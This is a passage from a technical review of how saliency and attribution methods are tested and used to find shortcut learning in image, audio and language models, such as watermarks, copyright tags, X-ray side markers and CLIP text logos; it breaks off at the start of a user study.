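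Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, combine many heatmaps into a table. A segmentation model divides each picture into named parts, such as eyes, mane and hooves, and the table lists the average attribution per pixel for each part. The method works even when a cue's position varies between pictures. They trained networks to tell horses from zebras, with a watermark in a random corner of some zebra pictures. The table built from LRP maps clearly showed the watermark's influence once about 15 per cent of the zebra pictures had one. Accuracy barely changed until the share reached 25 per cent.

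Hinns and Martens interpret this as early detection of a shortcut that does not show up in the accuracy. That is plausible, because a watermark can change the output without changing the label. But at 15 per cent, adding watermarks to the test pictures hardly changed the accuracy, so the high rank could also exaggerate the network's reliance. Measuring the change in the raw output would show which interpretation is right. Averaging the attribution per pixel also favours small parts. For example, a watermark of 100 pixels with a total attribution of 1 ranks above a mane of 1,000 pixels with a total of 5. The researchers also knew about the cue in advance, since they had put "watermark" on the list of parts to look for.

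Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, do not use such a list. They chose five target sounds to classify and paired each with a companion sound that often accompanies it. For each pair, they trained one classifier on recordings in which the target always came with its companion, and another on recordings without the companion. They then tested the first classifier with and without the companion sound. Recall in the table averages the classifier's accuracy on target recordings and its accuracy on other recordings.

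| Target and companion | Recall with companion | Recall without | Relevant concept named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter |
| Car and male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking |
| Bird and wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Continuous sound |
| Dog and clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

The drop was statistically significant for the first four pairs, so the researchers concluded that those four classifiers had learned the shortcut and the dog classifier had not.

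To find the shortcuts automatically, the method silences short stretches of a recording, measures how the classifier's output changes, and keeps the most important 10 per cent of the recording. Six audio-language models, which describe sounds in words, caption what remains. A language model then looks for concepts that recur in 30 recordings of the class but not in other classes, and keeps those that at least three of the six models agree on. The method named three of the four learned shortcuts specifically. It described the fourth, wind, only as "continuous sound", so a person would have to listen to it to identify the wind. It raised no false alarms about companion sounds for classifiers that hadn't learned the shortcut.

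An auditor who didn't know about the pairs would have more concepts to sort through. The concepts for the clean applause classifier included "Beep" and "Explosion" as well as "Applause". Bolaños and colleagues attribute "Explosion" to captioning errors and "Beep" to fragments of music. "Crowd noise" also appeared, and 21 of the 30 recordings had crowd-related labels, so this concept could reflect a real shortcut that nobody planted.

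It is also unclear how much the attribution step contributed. The applause recordings for the shortcut-trained classifier contained laughter by design, so captions of the full recordings might also have mentioned it. The only evidence that the step mattered comes from the dog recordings, which contained clocks that the method didn't name. Captioning randomly chosen stretches of the same recordings would show whether the method detects what the classifier uses or merely what is in the data.

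## Tests that randomise the model or remove the highlighted input

A method that finds planted features in one network may fail on another, so finding them is weak evidence about the heatmaps of a model already in use. Researchers therefore also test attributions on the model itself. They either randomise its weights and check whether the heatmap changes, or remove the highlighted parts of the input and check whether the output changes.

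### Replacing the trained weights

Everything a network has learned is in its weights. If a heatmap stays the same when someone replaces the weights with random numbers, it can't show what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test heatmaps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised one part of the network after another, starting with the layer nearest the output, and compared each new heatmap with the original. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large photograph classifier.

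A second test used a network trained on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of those labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The table shows what happened when they randomised the weights.

| Method | Effect on the heatmap |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes |
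| Grad-CAM | Changes |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | The signs soon bear no relation to the original, but the picture looks similar |
| Guided backpropagation | No change |
| Guided Grad-CAM (guided backpropagation times Grad-CAM) | No change |

The result for Integrated Gradients comes from multiplying by the pixel values. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the slopes of the output with respect to them are 3, −2, 2 and −1. Gradient times input gives scores of 0, 0, 2 and −1. If random weights change the slopes to −1, 4, −2 and 3, the scores become 0, 0, −2 and 3. Both signs flip, but the same two pixels stand out. In the same way, the outline of a bird was still visible in the Integrated Gradients maps after several blocks of the network had become random.

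Guided backpropagation produces maps much like an edge detector's, an image filter that uses no trained model. Adebayo and colleagues explain how this can happen in a network with one convolutional layer. In a patch of even colour, neighbouring neurons switch on or off together, so all the pixels have the same slope. At an edge, some neurons are on and others off, so the slopes differ and the outline shows up whatever the weights are. They suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

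Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. A method that used the weights only to generate random noise would pass, since new weights would give new noise. The gradient passes too, although it was unreliable at finding planted features.

### Whether the task explains the failures

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that heatmaps from a trained and an untrained network can be similar because both are correct. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. An untrained network already responds to its strokes, and a trained network should too. Most ImageNet photographs also have a single object in the middle, so the maps may look alike because of the choice of task.

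In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, because it affects both what the network learns and which images the researchers test it on. Yona and Greenfeld propose averaging the difference between the heatmaps over several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [ S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′) ] × Pr(t | x)

Here S is the heatmap for image x, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is an untrained network, and Pr(t | x) is the probability that the image comes from task t.

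They then designed tasks in which a trained network should depend on different parts of the image than an untrained one. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, the input was two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. The trained network's maps highlighted the espresso, while the untrained network's highlighted both photographs. This was true of the gradient and guided backpropagation, so both pass the revised test.

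These examples show that guided backpropagation sometimes depends on the weights, but they don't show that it works on the original tasks. If the difference is zero for ordinary digits and large for half digits, the average is above zero and the method passes, even though someone auditing an ordinary digit classifier would get a heatmap that looks the same whether or not the network has learned anything. The earlier proof about modified backward passes also suggests a reason for such failures that is unrelated to the task.

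Both sides agree that a useful heatmap must depend on the model. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that this requirement may be too weak to rank methods, and recent papers mostly use the test as a minimum requirement. The test is worth running on the network and images being studied, since a method's result on ImageNet may not hold for them.

### Deletion and insertion

The other kind of test checks the heatmap's ranking of the pixels against the model's output. Deletion works as follows:

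1. Rank the pixels or regions from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the top-ranked ones with a reference, such as black, the average colour or a blurred copy of the image.
3. Run the model and record the probability of the original class.
4. Repeat with more and more of the image replaced, until nothing is left.
5. Average the recorded probabilities, which gives the area under the curve.

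In the deletion test, a low average is good because it shows that removing the highlighted parts quickly lowers the output. Insertion starts from the reference image and adds the top-ranked parts first, so a high average is good.

Suppose a classifier gives a face a 0.9 probability of being happy and a blank image 0.1. The mouth adds 0.5, the cheeks 0.2, the brows 0.1 and the background nothing. One heatmap ranks the regions in that order and another ranks them in reverse.

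| Regions deleted | Correct order | Reverse order | Average over random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Deletion score | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Insertion score | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The insertion score adds no information here because each region contributes a fixed amount, so the insertion and deletion scores always sum to 1. If regions interact, the two scores can support opposite conclusions.

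### Removed pixels make strange pictures

If a test greys out part of a photograph and the classifier's output falls, the cause could be the missing information or the grey hole itself, which is unlike anything in the training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on pictures with the same kind of damage reached 63.53 per cent, so about five sixths of the drop came from the unfamiliar look of the pictures rather than from lost information.

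Hooker and colleagues' remedy, called remove-and-retrain or ROAR, computes a heatmap for every training and test image and replaces the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Better heatmaps should make the accuracy fall further. The team trained five networks for each setting and compared 18 variants of attribution methods on three collections of photographs.

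The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random selection of pixels to remove, although they had seemed to work without retraining. SmoothGrad did no better. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random selection. One squares the noisy gradient maps before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

Retraining makes the grey pixels familiar, but the test no longer measures the original network. Suppose a classifier of happiness uses only the cheeks, and a heatmap correctly highlights them. A new network trained on pictures without cheeks can learn to use the mouth and be just as accurate, so the correct heatmap gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide an effect until all of them are gone, and they look for sudden drops in accuracy as they remove more pixels. Such a drop shows that the removed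 pixels contained information about the label, but the original network may have used only some of it.

The shape of the removed region can also reveal the label. If a heatmap traces the lips precisely, the grey area is smile-shaped, and a new network can learn to recognise that shape.

Remove-and-retrain also seems to favour smooth heatmaps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM scored slightly better than the paper's own method on small photographs, but smoothing that method's maps closed the gap. A likely reason is that a network can predict scattered missing pixels from their neighbours much more easily than it can fill a large hole. This may also have helped the two successful relatives of SmoothGrad, because their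 maps tended to remove whole objects.

### Scores that measure different things

Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have produced incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. This is partly because faithfulness has several numerical definitions.

| Score | What the tester removes | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The top-ranked pixels, cumulatively | The average output that remains |
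| Perturbation curve | The most or the least relevant pixels first | The average drop in output |
| Single-pixel correlation | One pixel at a time | The correlation between each pixel's score and the drop |
| Set correlation | Many sets of the same size | The correlation between each set's total score and the drop |
| Remove-and-retrain | The top-ranked pixels in all images | The accuracy of a new network |

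*Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes the set correlation as a popular measure of fidelity. It can give a completely different result from the single-pixel version. Suppose both cues are present in the two-cue classifier's input, and a heatmap gives each cue 0.5 and the brows 0. Removing any one region doesn't change the output, so all the drops are 0 and the single-region correlation is undefined. With sets of two, removing both cues lowers the output by 1, and their scores add up to 1. The other two sets each have a total score of 0.5 and a drop of 0, so the set correlation is 1.

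In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues tested how consistent such scores are. They compared four attribution methods and an edge detector on one network trained on small photographs in ten categories. When they replaced the highest-rated pixels first, gradient times input scored best with the average colour as the replacement, but SHAP scored best with random colours. When they replaced the lowest-rated pixels first, the ranking reversed and the edge detector was among the best. Edge detectors give low ratings to large areas of even colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little that the network needs.

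They also checked whether the methods ranked in the same order on different images. Their measure, Krippendorff's α, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value was 0.48. Excluding the edge detector, which ranked low on most images, lowered the maximum to 0.37. A method's average score over thousands of images is therefore a poor guide to which method will do best on a new image.

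For SHAP, the drop from removing the most relevant pixels first correlated at 0.77 with the drop from removing the least relevant first. A large drop is good in the first case and bad in the second, so when SHAP did well on an image by one score, it tended to do badly by the other. This may be because some predictions are fragile and fall quickly whichever pixels one removes. Tomsett and colleagues stress that results from a single network show only that the scores can be unreliable.

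### Leaves that pass insertion and fail deletion

*AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) gives an example of two scores that disagree. The researchers trained a small network to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd, and it classified 99.52 per cent of the test images correctly. They then tested Grad-CAM and a variant, Grad-CAM++, on 200 images.

| | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
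|---|---|---|
| The two Grad-CAM methods | 0.932 and 0.925 | 0.356 and 0.340 |
| Random order | 0.902 | 0.225 |

The heatmaps were slightly better than random at insertion and clearly worse at deletion. Mandal and colleagues explain that a leaf fills most of the picture and shows signs of disease all over. The highlighted region is enough for a diagnosis, but so is the rest of the leaf after deletion.

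The two-cue classifier shows that this can happen. Suppose its output is 0.9 if the mouth or the cheeks are visible and 0.1 otherwise, and a heatmap ranks the mouth first, then the brows, the background and the cheeks. The heatmap's insertion score is 0.74, better than the 0.63 for random orders, because the mouth alone is enough to raise the output. Its deletion score is also 0.74, but here that is worse than the random 0.63, because the output stays high until the cheeks are removed last.

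The leaf study's deletion and insertion tests probably also used different fills for missing pixels. When the order is random, insertion is deletion in reverse, and both tests pass through pictures with the same proportions of pixels missing at random. If they use the same fill, their average scores should be about equal, as they are in both worked examples. In the leaf study, the random scores were 0.225 and 0.902.

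This network tolerated blur well but was very sensitive to noise, and the strongest noise reduced its accuracy to about 20 per cent. If the deletion test filled the gaps with a plain colour, randomly scattered gaps would resemble noise and could disrupt the network more than a single hole of the same total size, wherever the evidence was. The poor deletion scores could then reflect the shape of the gaps more than the quality of the heatmaps.

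Mandal and colleagues consider insertion the more informative score for such pictures. They may be right, but their argument would be stronger if they had chosen the score before seeing the results. The Grad-CAM maps also passed the randomisation test, becoming nearly uniform once the last layers were randomised. So a heatmap can depend on the trained weights and still rank the pixels worse than chance by one measure.

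### Searching for the highest score

Since deletion and insertion are numbers, a computer can search for the heatmap that does best on them. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, divide the picture into regions and build up an order step by step. They look for a set of regions X that maximises

F(X) = G(X) + G(all regions) − G(all regions except X)

where G is the model's output when only those regions are visible. F is high if X is enough to produce the output and the output falls without X. The simplest search tries every remaining region at every step. With 50 regions, that means 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 trials. PhaseWin drops unpromising regions early, so that the number of trials grows only in proportion to the number of regions.

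In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) instead train a second network to draw heatmaps that minimise the deletion score minus the insertion score. On one ImageNet classifier, the network scored 0.138 for deletion and 0.611 for insertion. Three more training steps on each test image improved these scores to 0.122 and 0.649. The best competing method scored 0.142 and 0.638.

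A high insertion score is direct evidence that revealing these regions first restores the output quickly, however someone found the order. But it would be circular to conclude that a method's heatmaps are more faithful in general because it wins on a score it was built to maximise. Kiourti and colleagues make the same objection to an earlier method that optimised a different score.

Schinagl and colleagues recognise that deletion and insertion are only proxies for the quality of an explanation, and warn that a search over single pixels could exploit quirks of the network. They therefore rank larger squares during training, vary their size and position, and report results on other tests too.

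### The same output by another route

Without such precautions, Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, searched directly for the pixels that give the highest insertion score. They found that the network often reached the original answer through different internal features, which they call pathway rerouting.

To detect it, they first run the network on the original image and switch off channels in a late layer, where each channel responds to one kind of pattern. They do this one channel at a time, always choosing the one that lowers the probability of the predicted class the most, until that probability has halved. They then repeat the insertion test with these channels switched off. ρ is the ratio of the new insertion score to the old one. If a heatmap's pixels raise the class probability through the same channels as the original image does, ρ should be low.

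The table shows results for one ImageNet network.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 |
| Direct search for insertion | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 |
| The same search with a constraint | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 |

The direct search had by far the best insertion score, but it kept 82 per cent of that score when the channels that had supported the original prediction were switched off. Switching off the same number of random channels hardly affected any method. In 97 per cent of cases with completely black images, the search also found a mask whose own pattern made this network predict the requested class.

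The constraint in the last row blocks any search step that would move the network's internal activity further from its activity on the original image. It reduced the success rate on black images to 0.1 per cent, but the insertion score was still slightly higher than Grad-CAM's.

People usually want to know why the network classified the original photograph as it did. The pixels found by the unconstrained search do produce the same output, which would be enough if faithfulness concerned only inputs and outputs. But a pattern that produces that output through different internal computations doesn't explain the original classification.

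Zhang and McMillan don't propose a value of ρ above which a heatmap is wrong. Switching off channels can put the network into an unnatural state, and even ordinary methods keep about 36 to 46 per cent of their insertion scores. The test also worked less well on a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches. The version of ρ used for this network was 0.453 for the unconstrained search, slightly lower than for two established methods.

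### Changing the features inside a language model

Attribution methods can also score internal features instead of pixels or words, and researchers can then change those features to test the scores. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They extracted 32,768 features using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into many features that are mostly inactive. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell positive from negative film reviews using these features, and used SHAP to explain the probe.

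They then increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. Across the 116 features they compared, the correlation between the size of the average SHAP score and the size of the effect was 0.256, so the scores gave some idea of which features mattered. The correlation between the signed scores and the direction of the effect was −0.054, which is not distinguishable from zero, so the scores gave no idea of whether increasing a feature raised or lowered that preference.

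Averaging probably explains much of the failure on direction. For a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is

weight × (average activity in the test sentences − average activity in the reference sentences)

Both sets of sentences are random samples from the same collection, so the difference between their averages is mostly chance. A feature with a weight of 2 and averages of 0.51 and 0.50 gets a score of 0.02. If the reference average had been 0.52, the score would have been −0.02. The probe's weights don't have this problem, and their correlation with the direction of the effect was 0.410. SHAP scores for single sentences also contained a weak signal, with an average correlation of 0.144 among the features active in each sentence.

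The researchers used SHAP to explain the probe but measured the effects in GPT-2. The probe may use features that contain information about the sentiment but have little influence on the next word GPT-2 predicts. The weak correlations therefore don't show that SHAP misrepresented the probe.

On a second probe, a small neural network, the attribution methods SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but at most 0.28 with the size of the measured effects. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that their attributions are correct, especially since the methods share much of the same arithmetic.

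Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited 100 pairs of sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, SHAP scores were 79 per cent accurate at distinguishing randomly chosen features from those whose activity had changed, where guessing would give 50 per cent. When they deleted the only emotional word in a sentence, accuracy was 52 per cent. In tests with planted watermarks, heatmaps also often detected a mark's presence better than its absence. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word may change many features slightly, so that no single one stands out.

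## Searches for unknown shortcuts in working models

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers already knew which cues the model should use, or at least weren't looking for new ones. The best argument for heatmaps is that they have helped people find real shortcuts in models that seemed to work well. Researchers often call relying on such a shortcut a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

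### A copyright tag on pictures of horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the local patterns in each part of a picture and applies a linear formula to the summary. On horses, the network scored 81.6 per cent in average precision and the older classifier 80.5 per cent, so the usual benchmark gave no reason to distrust either.

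The network's LRP heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's were brightest in the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. The researchers then found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset. They suspected that the Fisher vector classifier was using the tag, so they edited some pictures. When they erased the tag from a picture of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

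The heatmap led the researchers to the tag, which people had missed in years of using the dataset. The heatmap alone could not establish that the classifier relied on the tag, partly because the two classifiers needed different LRP rules, which could also have made their heatmaps look different. The edits showed that the classifier did rely on the tag in those pictures. They don't show that the tag explains all of its success with horses, since about four fifths of the horse pictures have no tag. Many of the untagged pictures show riding competitions, and their heatmaps often highlighted the hurdles.

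### Side markers on chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way to see what the networks had learned. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites, and the negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

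The first sign of trouble came from tests on X-rays from other hospitals, where the networks lost half of their predictive performance. This suggested that they had learned to recognise the sources of the images. To find out how, the researchers used Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, in this case COVID-negative training images. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the two sources. Other highlighted areas included the edges of the image and the shoulders.

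The researchers then swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds as much in the positive image, and only four raised them more in the negative one. They also moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tend to appear in the positive images, and the odds rose by a factor of about 700.

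The random patches make this a better test than painting over the marker, because they show that an unnatural-looking edit alone rarely has such a large effect. The heatmaps narrowed the search to a few regions, and the swaps showed that the networks responded to those regions, and how strongly and in which direction.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. They infer this from several results, since no single edit measures it. Half of the performance disappeared at other hospitals, and some of the rest could also come from shortcuts, because both datasets contained differences in how patients were positioned. A good result at a new hospital would therefore not have proved that the networks relied on real signs of the disease.

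Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data without using attributions. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness. If such a network can tell the positive and negative images in a dataset apart, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Some cues have no particular location, so a heatmap shows them poorly, but this method can find them. However, someone has to think of the shortcut first, and finding it in the data doesn't show that a particular model uses it.

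### Models trained without labels for the task

Developers often build classifiers on top of a larger model trained on images without labels for the task. CLIP, for example, was trained to match images to their captions. It turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the developer only has to train a small classifier on those numbers. A shortcut in the representation can affect every classifier that uses it.

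Such a model has no output for "truck" or "COVID-19" that an attribution could explain. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, instead explain why the model treats two images as similar. If Φₖ(x) is the k-th number in the representation of image x, the similarity of two images is

Σₖ Φₖ(x) × Φₖ(x′)

A variant of LRP called BiLRP divides this sum among pairs of patches, with one patch from each image:

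R(p, q) = Σₖ Rₖ(p) × R′ₖ(q)

Here Rₖ(p) is the ordinary LRP score of patch p for Φₖ(x), and R′ₖ(q) is the score of patch q for Φₖ(x′). The result is a set of lines linking the patches in the two pictures that are responsible for their similarity.

For CLIP, the strongest lines linked the text logos in the lower left corners of two pictures of garbage trucks. For two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, the lines linked the trucks. To test whether CLIP's use of the logo mattered, the researchers trained classifiers for eight kinds of truck on each model and added a similar logo to all 400 test pictures.

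| Model underneath the classifier | Accuracy on original pictures | Accuracy with the logo added |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| CLIP without five feature maps that respond to text | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| A network trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% |

Only the CLIP classifier became clearly worse, and 55 per cent of its errors were trucks that it mistook for garbage trucks. Removing the feature maps that respond most strongly to text almost eliminated the problem. Adding the logo to every picture lowered its accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points, a smaller drop than would be expected if CLIP recognised garbage trucks mainly by their logos, as the lines between the logos in the heatmap could suggest.

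The evidence is weaker for PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. BiLRP linked pairs of COVID-positive X-rays through text on the images. A classifier built on the model wrongly labelled 40 per cent of the negative X-rays from one source as positive, but this was only ten errors among the 25 such X-rays in the test set. The researchers attribute the errors to the model's use of text, which is plausible, but the sources also differ in other ways. Erasing the text and running the classifier again would test this explanation directly.

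Kauffmann and colleagues also studied a simple model for factory inspection, which flags a product if its picture differs too much from pictures of normal products. The heatmaps mostly highlighted real defects, but some of the attribution fell on the background. To find out why, they inserted a step that splits each picture into coarse and fine patterns and recombines them. This leaves the model's output unchanged but lets LRP score each pattern. The background attribution came mainly from very fine detail, so the model might fail if something removed that detail.

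They tested this by switching to a resizing method that produces smoother pictures. The share of defects the model missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent, even though the pictures were arguably better. Blurring the input made the model much more robust to the change. Smoother pictures lower every product's score, so lowering the threshold for flagging a product might also catch some of the missed defects.

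The researchers present their paper as the first to show Clever Hans effects in models trained without labels, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported them in every inspection-style model in its comparison.

### Grouping the heatmaps of one model

A few striking heatmaps may not be typical of a model. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, to sort the heatmaps for a whole class:

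1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every picture of the class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Link similar heatmaps and use the eigenvalues of the resulting network of links to estimate how many groups there are. If four eigenvalues are close to 0 and the fifth is much larger, for example, there are probably four groups.
4. Look at the groups and work out what the pictures in each have in common.

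SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. The classifier focused on the horse and rider in one group, and on hurdles and similar surroundings in another. In the other two it focused on the tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network, which had looked sound in the horse example. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had filled the space around each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes, this padding was usually plain blue sky, and one group of heatmaps highlighted the padding. People had examined heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

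This is perhaps the best evidence that combining heatmaps helps, because the clustering found something that people had missed in the same heatmaps. But SpRAy groups heatmaps, and those groups may not correspond to different ways the model works. If LRP misrepresents the model in the same way on many pictures, those pictures can also form a distinct group.

### Comparing heatmaps from several models

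More recent methods compare the audited model with other models. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, which tests whether a model relies on cues related to a particular attribute, such as a person's sex. It requires two additional models. One is trained on the same task using data in which the attribute is balanced across the labels, and the other is trained to predict the attribute.

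OSCAR divides the images into regions and ranks the regions by their average attribution in each image. It then takes each region's median rank over all images, which gives one ranking per model. It removes from the other two rankings whatever the balanced model's ranking can predict, then correlates what is left. A high partial correlation means that the audited model differs from the balanced model in the same way as the model that predicts sex.

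Suppose the task is to recognise blond hair and there are only four regions. These ranks, with 1 for the most important region, give a partial correlation of 0.80:

| Region | Balanced model | Audited model | Model that predicts sex | Share of the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2% |
| Eyes | 2 | 3 | 2 | −8% |
| Mouth | 3 | 1 | 1 | 76% |
| Background | 4 | 4 | 4 | 30% |

The mouth contributes most, as one would hope, because the audited model and the sex model both rank it first. But the background contributes 30 per cent even though all three models rank it last. This is because the audited model and the sex model both rank it even lower than the balanced model's ranking predicts, and the calculation counts this as agreement. A map of these shares can therefore highlight regions that have little importance in any of the models.

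Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, after deliberately skewing the training data. For example, all but 50 of the 10,000 training faces were of blond women or non-blond men.

| Images | Task | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | Blond hair | 0.85 to 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | Fluid around the lungs | 0.76 to 0.92 |
| Brain scans | Alzheimer's disease | 0.89 |

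When the researchers made the training data less skewed, the correlation dropped below zero for faces and approached zero for X-rays, so it tracks how strongly the training data encouraged the shortcut. A simpler check is whether a linear classifier can predict a person's sex from the model's internal features. This check barely distinguished the skewed face model (AUROC 0.982) from the balanced one (0.972), so a model can contain information about sex without relying on it for the task.

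The strongest evidence again comes from an intervention. The researchers weakened the internal features in regions that OSCAR linked to sex and strengthened those in regions it linked to the task. For one face model, accuracy in the worst of the four groups defined by sex and hair colour rose from 21 to 75 per cent. When they applied the weakening and strengthening in the wrong places, it averaged 21 per cent. The same procedure was much less effective for X-rays, raising the worst group's accuracy from 26 to 30 per cent in one model and slightly lowering it in another.

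OSCAR's significance test probably overstates the significance of the correlation. It compares the correlation with results from randomly shuffled regions, which treats each region as independent evidence. But the standard Grad-CAM map of ResNet-50, one of the networks in the study, has only 7 by 7 cells. OSCAR enlarges this map and divides it into many more regions, so neighbouring regions have similar scores for reasons unrelated to any shortcut.

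A single ranking for the whole dataset can also hide shortcuts that affect only some images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore make the comparison for each image and sort the resulting maps into eight overlapping groups. In one group of faces, the model misclassified nine of the ten most typical images. Nine of the ten showed men and eight showed people with blond hair, a combination rare in training. The groups also helped predict errors on new images. The 20% of images that looked riskiest contained well over 20% of the errors.

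The researchers then covered an eighth of each image to check whether the highlighted regions affected the model. The table shows how this changed the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups, in percentage points. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

| Images and network | Gap before | Shortcut regions covered | Task regions covered | Random regions covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ResNet-50 | 27.6 | +1.2 | +42.2 | +10.9 |
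| Faces, ViT-B/16 | 23.7 | +4.4 | +50.7 | +8.8 |
| Chest X-rays, ResNet-50 | 41.4 | −5.9 | +5.4 | −5.7 |
| Chest X-rays, ViT-B/16 | 36.9 | −7.3 | +21.4 | +23.2 |

If a shortcut in the highlighted regions caused the gap, covering those regions should reduce it. Covering them didn't reduce the gap for faces, and for X-rays with ResNet-50, covering random regions worked about as well. Only the last row clearly fits the explanation. Covering the task regions did far more harm in the face models, so the maps of the task seem more reliable than the maps of the shortcut.

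Changing the internal features worked better. Weakening shortcut regions while strengthening task regions reduced the gap by 12.8 points for the X-ray transformer and by 4.0 to 7.7 points for faces, but by only 0.1 points for X-rays with ResNet-50. Since this changes both kinds of region at once, some of the improvement could come from the stronger task features. Achara and colleagues warn against treating the maps as proof of what causes the model's decisions.

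Both methods require someone to name the attribute first, so neither searches for a completely unknown shortcut. They are more useful for locating a suspected shortcut and identifying which images it affects.

### Whether people notice a faulty model

The researchers in these cases were experts who had time to follow up a suspicious heatmap. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested whether other people could also use heatmaps to judge a model. The study asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with the model's predictions and heatmaps, then answered whether they would recommend the model for sale, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

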